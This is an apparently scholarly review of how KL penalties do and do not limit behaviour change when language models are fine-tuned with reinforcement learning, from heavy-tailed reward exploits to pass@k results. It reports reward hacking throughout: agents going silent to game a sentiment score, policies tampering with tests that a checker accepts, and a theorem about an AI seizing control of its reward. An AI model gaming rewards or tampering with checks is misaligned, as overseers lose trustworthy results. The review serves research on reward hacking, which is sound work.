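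In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves almost exactly like the base model in 99,999 of 100,000 outputs. The remaining output has a reward of at least a million. Since c can be any number, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL. Kwa and colleagues prove this for language models by reweighting complete texts and then working out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. Their proof assumes the reward depends only on the finished text and has a finite average under the base model.

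They prove that when the reward has a light tail, a limited KL permits only a limited average reward, and the gain vanishes as the KL approaches zero. For the exponential tail in the table, raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL of at least 7.6 nats, which is achieved by tilting the whole distribution.

These results matter most when the reward is a flawed measure of what people want. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, some policies have an enormous reward and almost no KL, but no more utility on average than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

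Kwa and colleagues prove a much more hopeful result for the case where error and utility are independent and both light-tailed. The factor exp(reward/β) then splits into one factor for utility and one for error, so π* tilts towards high utility as if there were no error. As β shrinks, average utility grows without limit, provided that utility has no maximum and the tails are light enough to keep Z finite. They acknowledge that real errors do not appear to be independent of utility, and suggest that this dependence explains why earlier researchers found that optimising a reward model too hard lowers true quality.

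The theorem for heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy tails, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no best policy and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow without limit than that the KL shrinks to zero. They are more worried about training methods that hold the KL near a target. Under a fixed KL budget, a policy that already exploits the error might gain more reward by making the exploit more extreme and giving up some quality to stay within it.

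Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this pattern by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, on an artificial reward: a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The program adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the word filled much of the text, and the reward passed one billion. They note that limiting the size of rewards, as many training recipes do, would have prevented this.

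*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a less obvious distortion. The test raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which gave extreme scores far more influence but preserved the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed. The paper's explanation is that the KL is an average over the policy's outputs, so it need not increase in proportion to a rare but extreme departure.

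### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The scores were approximately normal for the Pythia-based model on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the texts from the chat model, which is a more realistic base model.

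Later measurements on ordinary outputs mostly agree, although the distributions are often not normal as a whole. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that the scores for a single prompt form two overlapping normal distributions with all three reward models it used. *BEACON* (2025) finds roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with outliers on occasional prompts. In every example plotted in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the top fifth of scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B closely fits a normal curve, though the rest of the distribution does not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) plots 8,192 scores for each of four prompts. All four distributions are skewed towards low scores, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a heavy tail of high ones.

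These samples do not reach far into the tail. The highest of 8,192 scores is roughly a one-in-8,192 event, and a policy could produce only outputs that rare with a KL divergence of about 9 nats. A policy allowed a larger divergence could produce outputs that none of these tests would be likely to sample.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings directly, using gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Their best string, 133 tokens long, had a Starling reward of 2.24 but a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise matched the chat model would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. (Their printed formula gives 0.019 because it uses an average base reward of 0.33, while the stated gain requires −0.33.) For the same KL, a policy could keep only the best one in 630,000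 of the chat model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues point out that conditioning on high reward in this way would gain far more.

The search shows that this string is a poor exploit, since its tokens are so improbable that the KL penalty for producing it far exceeds the reward it gains. The search does not rule out better exploits, because it covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and Kwa and colleagues say that a stronger method might find a heavier tail. An exploit that works in many natural wordings would also incur a much smaller KL penalty than any single string, for the reason given above.

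Estimates of a tail can be wrong in either direction. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier and found apparently heavy tails in the outputs of four language models. The heavy tails disappeared when he converted the classifier's probabilities to logits, because they came from scores piling up near the maximum of 1. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, added noise also had a large effect on the shape of the tail, but the effect shrank by a factor of 30 when he used 30,000 prompts. He notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail model or check whether their estimates were stable. His experiments did not include reward models, so they are a reason for caution about the light-tailed finding but not evidence against it.

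Zhang and colleagues offer a more direct challenge by training a policy to attack a reward model. They accept that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to raise its score from the same Skywork model whose upper tail had looked normal in the earlier test. The program passed the policy's token IDs to the reward model without converting them to text, which let the policy exploit sequences that are meaningless to a reader. With a KL penalty, very high scores became more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The Skywork score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell.

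This shows that a light tail on ordinary samples does not guarantee one under attack. It does not confirm the premise of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues. That premise concerns the distribution of rewards under the base model, but Zhang and colleagues measured rewards under policies that training had already changed. Also, a distribution can have a heavier tail than the normal and still be light-tailed.

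Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form by using a bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 in RLVR. An average reward between 0 and 1 cannot grow without limit, and an exploit that appears once in 100,000 outputs adds at most 0.00001 to it. To gain much, the policy has to use the exploit often, which requires more KL. But a bounded reward does not change the minimum KL needed to make a rare behaviour common. If a program wrongly accepts a one-in-a-million way of cheating, the policy can still make it the usual answer with less than 14 nats of KL.

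## Experiments on how far behaviour moves for a given KL

The minimum KL values calculated above determine which policies fit within a given KL limit, but not whether training finds those policies or how much probability a base model gives to behaviour that no person would show. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) addresses both questions with a theorem about an ideal imitator and an experiment on a real language model.

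The worry starts from a gap between people and a model that imitates them. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, and an imitator presses it 1% of the time. KL(person||imitator) is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is very good by the measure that pre-training minimises. If a policy also presses the button 1% of the time, KL(policy||imitator) is zero but KL(policy||person) is infinite. The penalty in reinforcement learning measures only the policy's distance from the imitator.

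### Why an ideal imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

The theorem replaces the language model with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The method treats every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data comes from. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as data arrives, and the prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

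Suppose an imitator has only two hypotheses about a demonstrator, both of them programs. The first predicts that the demonstrator will always work honestly. The second is 20 bits longer and makes the same predictions until the first power cut, then predicts that the demonstrator will press one key forever. Until the power fails, both programs predict every action equally well, so even after a million honest actions the second still has 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. Once the power fails, the imitator gives endless key-pressing a probability of about one in a million. A policy that then presses the key forever has a KL of 13.9 nats from the imitator, however long it goes on.

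The general proof puts a search for high reward in place of the key-pressing. It has four steps:

1. Pick a target v just below the highest expected utility available, and write a program that searches for a policy that exceeds it. Call that policy the optimiser.
2. Pick an event E that has never happened. For every program in the imitator's collection, build a counterpart that behaves identically until E happens and then acts as the optimiser would.
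3. Each counterpart is at most Δ bits longer than its original, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The two have made the same predictions so far, so the data hasn't changed this ratio.
4. When E happens, the counterparts together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the optimiser's actions. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the optimiser gives it.

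Taking logarithms and averaging over the optimiser's actions gives the bound:

KL(optimiser||imitator) ≤ Δ bits = Δ × ln 2 nats

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the utility function, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant for the code common to every case, such as the search procedure.

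The October 2024 preprint gives this bound as Δ / log 2, which doesn't follow from its last inequality if the logarithm is natural. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats, so the conversion should multiply by ln 2 instead of dividing. For Δ = 20, the correct bound is 13.9 nats and the printed one is 28.9. The printed bound still holds, but it is about twice as large as it needs to be. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1 and the two versions agree.

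The bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or on how long the policy keeps acting after E. The amount of training data affects it only through E, since more data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection improves extremely slowly, since the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also copy the imitator, without adding any KL, until a simple new event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget to switch behaviour.

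They call this dangerous because the simplest way to get near-maximal reward may be to take control of the reward itself and keep people from interfering. A developer would then want the KL constraint to keep the policy well short of the optimum, and by the theorem only a fairly tight limit on the total KL could do so. They don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure, though. They show that under a limit on total variation distance, another common measure of the gap between two distributions, only the actions that maximise expected utility become more probable, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

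The theorem leaves open the size of Δ, which determines how worrying the bound is. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant d as small. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes long, but it would put the bound at 693 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty would be 0.69, which is less than the full range of a utility between 0 and 1, but 693 nats is far above any budget in their experiment. The result about future events is also weaker than it sounds. Its proof uses events such as the clock reaching a particular step, which can be easy to describe but very far off, as with step 10^100. The paper relies on an analogy to argue that simple new events happen often enough to matter, comparing them to the road conditions that self-driving cars keep meeting and that their enormous datasets don't contain.

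### A teacher that learns to say nothing

The experiment tests whether a real language model leaves similar openings. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The trained agent wrote the teacher's lines, and its KL was measured against the same Mixtral model. After each student reply, a small DistilBERT classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The agent was trained to maximise the sum of these scores over an episode, which ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

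Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but could not tune it. When the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a hard limit on the total KL per episode into the policy. At each token, the network output a distribution and the share of the remaining KL to use, and the program mixed that distribution with the base model's in the proportion that used that amount. The limit rose from zero to 10 or 20 nats per episode over the first half of training. Because the limit controlled the total KL directly, the experiment is unusually informative about how much KL a change in behaviour requires.

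They ran three training runs with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of too little optimisation. That left three agents at each budget, all in a single scenario.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent exchange uses very few tokens, so an agent that keeps both sides silent can collect many of these rewards before the transcript runs out. The policy also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which left room for more silent exchanges. With 10 nats, the agents did not have enough KL to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence and had moderate success.

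Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so the agent added little KL by staying silent. Silence is therefore a rare mode in the sense used above.

Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on transcripts of 512 tokens with the same total KL, which halved the average per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a policy with a lower average might be expected to look more like the base model. An agent with 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as one with 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, but it gave empty replies much more consistently. They advise developers to watch the total KL.

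To measure how much the conversations had changed, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model from OpenAI, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

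The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points either way, so the direction of every comparison is clear. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but it should be able to tell when a teacher has stopped talking.

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that, among the people who wrote the training data, even one in 22,000 such conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Since e^10 is about 22,026, if they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from those people while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. This is the practical counterpart of the button example.

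The formula for the minimum KL makes the argument more exact but somewhat weaker. If a policy shows a behaviour in every episode and has a KL of 10 nats from the base model, the base model must produce that behaviour in at least one episode in 22,026. If the policy shows it in only half of its episodes, a base rate of about one in two billion is enough. The one-in-22,026 minimum therefore applies only to a description of silence that fits nearly every episode, and the agents with 10 nats succeeded only in part. For an agent that is silent in every episode at 20 nats, the base rate must be at least one in 485 million. The other half of the argument is a judgement about how people write, and no corpus counts support it. Web text includes broken transcripts and forms with blank fields, so a model could have learned that empty turns tend to follow empty turns.

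Cohen and colleagues are careful about how far the experiment supports the theorem. Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, and both Mixtral and their agent, a single trained layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. In the theorem, the optimal policy is simple because a short program can search for it. The experiment doesn't test that step, because silence is simple for a more ordinary reason. They claim to have confirmed that reinforcement learning can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour with a small KL divergence. The tendency of language models to continue repetitive text would explain the same result without Bayesian reasoning, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

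A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compares the result to adversarial examples, which are images that fool a classifier after changes too small for a person to notice. In both cases, an optimiser finds a small change that has a large effect. The commenter suggests that the strange policies might stand out if developers applied the KL penalty to a summary of the output as well as to its tokens, but says this would need testing.

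### True reward as the KL grows

Cohen and colleagues offer their result as a partial explanation of an older and better-documented pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of a model's answers changes as its KL from the starting model rises. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against these imperfect proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

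In both cases the true reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. With D for the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the true reward R:

Best-of-n: R = D × (a − b × D)

Reinforcement learning: R = D × (a − b × ln D)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies have a smaller b, so the decline starts later and is gentler. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at D = a/(2b) for best-of-n and D = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. By these formulas, all the improvement is gone at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

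One question from their appendix shows the decline on a small scale. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A very small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers and a sentence about tornadoes highest among 100. From the first to the second, the KL rose from 1.4 to 3.6 nats and the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, however. With 30,000 answers, the highest-scoring one was about potholes, and the true reward was back up to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

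Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, both as that reward rose and as it later fell. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which another policy could show a rare behaviour far more often than best-of-n for the same KL, because that calculation was about the best possible policy. The reward-tilted distribution π* has the highest proxy reward available for its KL, so training that does worse than best-of-n must be well short of it. Much of the KL in those runs came from changes that did not raise the reward. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that raise the KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, and that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL. They conclude that KL is a useful scale for one method of training but a poor one for comparing methods.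 The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak in true reward.

Most of their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy's score at a given KL but not the true reward. It made training settle at a lower KL on the same curve of true reward, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the algorithm's settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not lead to a better policy at that distance. Policy size also had little effect on the KL at which true reward peaked, which was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

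Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It also finds that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as answer length, which is consistent with the idea that simple behaviour changes first when KL is limited. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that best-of-n often beats KL-penalised reinforcement learning in win rate for a given KL, so the inefficiency that Gao and colleagues saw is not peculiar to their setup. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also considers the amount of data. Up to a constant factor, performance grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number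 of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Extra KL therefore stops helping beyond a certain budget, and doubling that budget requires squaring the number of comparisons.

### Small KL and retained abilities

The best evidence that a small KL means a small change in behaviour comes from research on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal success on the new task, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty.

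Reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but weakened the older abilities, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same difference. The internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs also stayed closer to the original model's after reinforcement learning, with a similarity score of 0.94, compared with 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

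To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to say whether a digit was even or odd. They accepted any digit of the right parity as an answer, so many different policies could be perfectly correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing. Across both training methods, the forward KL from the original network, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL accounted for 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

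The figure for the language models was lower, at 71%, which they attribute partly to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The 96% comes from the toy task, though Lambert quotes it in his textbook as though it held across training methods generally.

Two further tests suggest that the distance from the original model matters more than the algorithm. In the toy task, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers kept the KL about as low as GRPO did, whereas a method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning. A policy seems to stay close to the original model because it learns from its own samples.

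Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. If the set of possible policies is flexible enough, this is the filtered model discussed earlier. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the correct samples exactly, or with errors whose sum is finite, and that the set of possible policies has a geometric property that, as they acknowledge, neural networks generally lack. Real runs can end at a different policy, as when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model on a task with two acceptable answers and it almost always learned to give only one, which has a higher KL than keeping both. On-policy training appears to stay closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does, but without reaching the minimum KL.

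### Whether a sharp change can coexist with retained abilities

The forgetting results concern average performance on unrelated tasks, and their best predictor is the forward KL, which averages over the base model's outputs. A behaviour that the base model almost never shows hardly enters that average. Consider the smallest possible KL in each direction when a behaviour becomes more frequent than its original one in a million:

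| Frequency under the policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 13.6 | 4.6 |

The forward KL would be practically the same if the behaviour had started at one in a trillion, because it measures only how much of the base model's usual behaviour the policy has given up. If a model starts cheating in half of its attempts, the forward KL is 0.69 nats. If it does so on only one prompt in 1,000, the average over prompts is 0.0007 nats. Forward KL was the measure that best predicted forgetting, and by that measure such a model should retain nearly everything it knew. As far as the mathematics goes, a model can therefore change sharply on some prompts and still keep its abilities.

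A preference for nearby solutions can favour the unwanted behaviour. Suppose that on a hard programming task the base model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts and tampers with the tests once in a thousand. If the checker accepts both, then among policies that always pass, the one closest to the base model tampers 99.9% of the time and has a KL of 6.9 nats. A policy that always solves the problem honestly has a KL of at least 13.8 nats. On an easier task, where the base model succeeds honestly half the time and tampers once in a million, the same preference keeps tampering down to about two attempts in a million. So the tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues describe is protective where the base model is already competent, but can do harm where the base model is more likely to cheat than to solve the task. Their language-model tasks checked answers against known solutions,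 so the results were unlikely to reveal this difference.

There is direct evidence that changes at a few tokens can produce most of the effect of reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared trained models with their base models on the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems, measuring how much the next-token distributions differed at each position. After training with *DAPO*, whose recipe has no KL penalty, more than 83% of positions showed almost no difference. After training with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe, over 98% showed almost none. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

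The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote an answer raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to the base model's level. On average, the differences between the models were largest near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, but they also appeared sporadically later.

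This fits a policy that incurs KL at a few decisions and then continues much as the base model would. But it concerns a gain in ability, and it doesn't establish that the total KL was small. If 17% of the positions in a 5,000-token answer change, that is 850 positions, and their contributions add up. *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats at any position. A token whose probability rises from one in a thousand to near certainty scores almost the same as one that rises from one in a million, so these figures don't determine the total KL.

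None of these experiments measures the total KL, the older abilities and a sharp change in conduct together. Cohen and colleagues controlled the total KL but did not test whether their agents had lost other abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested other abilities but did not look for narrow changes. A brief search found no runs from 2025 or 2026 that report a total KL alongside reward hacking. For example, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the direction in which training moves the weights rather than the total KL. That direction changes much more in runs that learn to exploit a shortcut than in clean runs, and restricting updates to directions from clean runs delays the exploit.

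The closest experiments are the runs with heavy-tailed rewards by Kwa and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Both groups distorted the reward on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how much KL an exploit takes when developers have overlooked a flaw in the reward.

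## What finite sampling puts out of reach

A defender of the support argument can drop the claim about exact zeros and keep most of the conclusion. Reinforcement learning directly reinforces only outputs that the policy generates, and a run generates a limited number of them. A string with probability 10^-18 is inside a softmax model's support, but a run will almost certainly never sample it. In this revised version of the argument, training is limited by which outputs the policy is likely enough to generate during a run.

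If a behaviour has probability p in each independent sample, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Probability per sample | 16 samples | 1,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 15% | over 99.9% | practically certain |
| One in 10,000 | 0.16% | 9.5% | practically certain |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 63% |
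| One in a billion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.1% |
| One in 10 trillion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A behaviour with probability p has a substantial chance of appearing in n samples only once n is close to 1/p. Its log-probability must therefore be at least about −ln n, which is −13.8 nats for a million samples and −20.7 nats for a billion.

The relevant number of samples, n, depends on the behaviour. A solution to one particular problem can appear only when the program samples that problem, perhaps a few hundred times in a run. A general habit, such as opening the file with the expected answers, can appear in any sample. Finite sampling is therefore less likely to exclude a general bad habit than an equally rare solution to a single problem.

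### Empirical support

Wu and colleagues develop this repair in *The Invisible Leash*, which they first posted in July 2025 and later revised. The first version begins with exact support. It proves that training on the policy's own samples cannot discover a correct answer that the base model gives zero probability, and that the trained model cannot outperform the base model when both have unlimited samples. Neither result restricts a softmax model. With unlimited samples, both models would eventually solve every problem whose answer they are allowed to write.

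Softmax probabilities are never zero, so the first version uses empirical support, the set of correct completions with a probability above some threshold ε, such as 10^−4. Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly all long answers. On one mathematics benchmark, the base model in the main comparison averaged 0.42 nats of entropy per token and 5,700 tokens per answer. A typical answer therefore has a log-probability of about −2,400 nats, far below the threshold even on a problem the model nearly always solves.

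The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* defines a question as accessible to a model if correct responses have a total probability above ε under the model. In the experiments, a question counts as solved if at least one sampled response passes the checker.

The first version also tries to prove that rare completions stay rare. It considers a single update that mixes the reward-tilted policy with a share γ of some exploratory distribution. If the policy before the update has a KL of at most δ from the base model, the bound on a rare completion's new probability, with β as the weight of the KL penalty, is

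γ + (1 − γ) × exp(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

Here τ is a small threshold for the tail. Since no probability exceeds one, the bound is uninformative once δ reaches 0.5 nats. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is 22,026, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about a billionth of a nat. The agents that learned to stay silent in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues had 10 or 20 nats.

*SAGE* says Wu and colleagues proved a stronger theorem, that training with a reverse-KL penalty cannot expand empirical support at all. The revised *Invisible Leash* proves nearly the opposite for the ideal optimum. When the reward is 0 or 1, reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least one. A question just under the threshold can therefore move above it, and the chance of at least one success in k samples never falls.

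The revision also corrects the first version's claim that reinforcement learning can only reduce the entropy of the output distribution. In its counterexample, the base model is right 10% of the time and reweighting raises this to 50%. If there is one right and one wrong output, the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats.

### Questions gained and lost

The experiments in *The Invisible Leash* address a dispute about pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by RLVR score higher than their base models when k is small, but the base models often score higher when k is large. Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed a recipe for prolonged training called ProRL, reached a different conclusion. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL team argued that earlier studies had concentrated on mathematics, where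 base models may already have had too much training. The team reported large gains, even at high k, on puzzles that were difficult for the base model.

Wu and colleagues compared several trained models with the models they started from, on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and language puzzles. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, they counted 48 questions gained and 175 lost. A gained question is one that only the trained model solved, and a lost question is one that only the base model solved. The counts for other models were:

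| Trained model | Samples per question (mathematics / other) | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 / 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 / 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 256 / none | 761 | 83 | 104 |

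Chance produces some gains and losses. If a question has a success probability of 1/8,192 under both models, each model has a 63% chance of solving it in 8,192 samples, and 23% of the time only the base model will solve it. But chance would make gains and losses about equally common, and a split of 48 to 175 is far too uneven to be due to chance. The splits for Phi4-Reason-Plus and OLMo could easily be.

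The raw counts also favour losses because the base models had already solved most of the questions. ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 6.4% of the 2,563 questions its base model had solved and gained 4.3% of the 841 it had not. AceReason lost 2.0% and gained 4.4%. Losses outnumber gains in every row, but in most rows the percentage gained is higher than the percentage lost.

Results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles, depend heavily on the number of attempts. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data.

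| Task | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Many attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power function | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

On hard graph colouring, the models before and after training both solve every puzzle within 2,048 attempts, so by that measure training did not expand the set of puzzles the model can solve. With a single attempt, however, the model usually fails before training and almost always succeeds after it. The support argument is supposed to predict how far training can change behaviour, but here behaviour changed greatly on puzzles that both models could already solve.

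Wu and colleagues found that the base model often gave answers in a form the checker did not accept, so they clarified the instructions and made the checker more tolerant. They suggest that some of the gains that remained after these changes come from learning to format answers, and others from combining operations that the base model could already perform, but not reliably enough to finish a whole puzzle.

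With a large sampling budget, a base model can also get credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the "lost" questions may therefore be ones that the base model never knew how to solve. Wu and colleagues cite a proposal to count a response only if its reasoning is also correct, and report that RLVR looks better by that measure.

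### What zero successes can establish

When a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its success probability could still be as high as 0.00037, by the usual 95% confidence bound. An answer with that probability is 7.9 nats from certainty. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, π* at β = 0.1 would give it a probability of 89%. But the true probability could also be one in 10^100, and the 8,192 failures would look the same. A question that neither model solved may therefore need only slightly more samples than were drawn, or far more than anyone could draw.

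The bound applies only to the sampling settings used. Wu and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the distribution by dividing the logits by 0.6 before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this temperature lowers the rarer one to about 0.0005, and top-p sampling then removes it. Training that samples from the unmodified softmax would draw that token once in 100 samples on average.

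The losses need a different explanation from the gains, because the support argument predicts only that training will not add solutions. The revised *Invisible Leash* proves that the ideal reweighted policy would not lower pass@k on any question, so the lost questions reflect how far real training departs from that ideal. They are good evidence of collapse but weak evidence for a fixed boundary around the base model. Earlier sections traced collapse to unequal sampling and to limits on what a network can represent.

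### Solutions lost at the first step

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (August 2026), Zhou and Li trace much of the lost breadth to the start of solutions. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a player could begin with "4 ×" or "5 −". A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share a model finds and group the solutions by their first number and operator.

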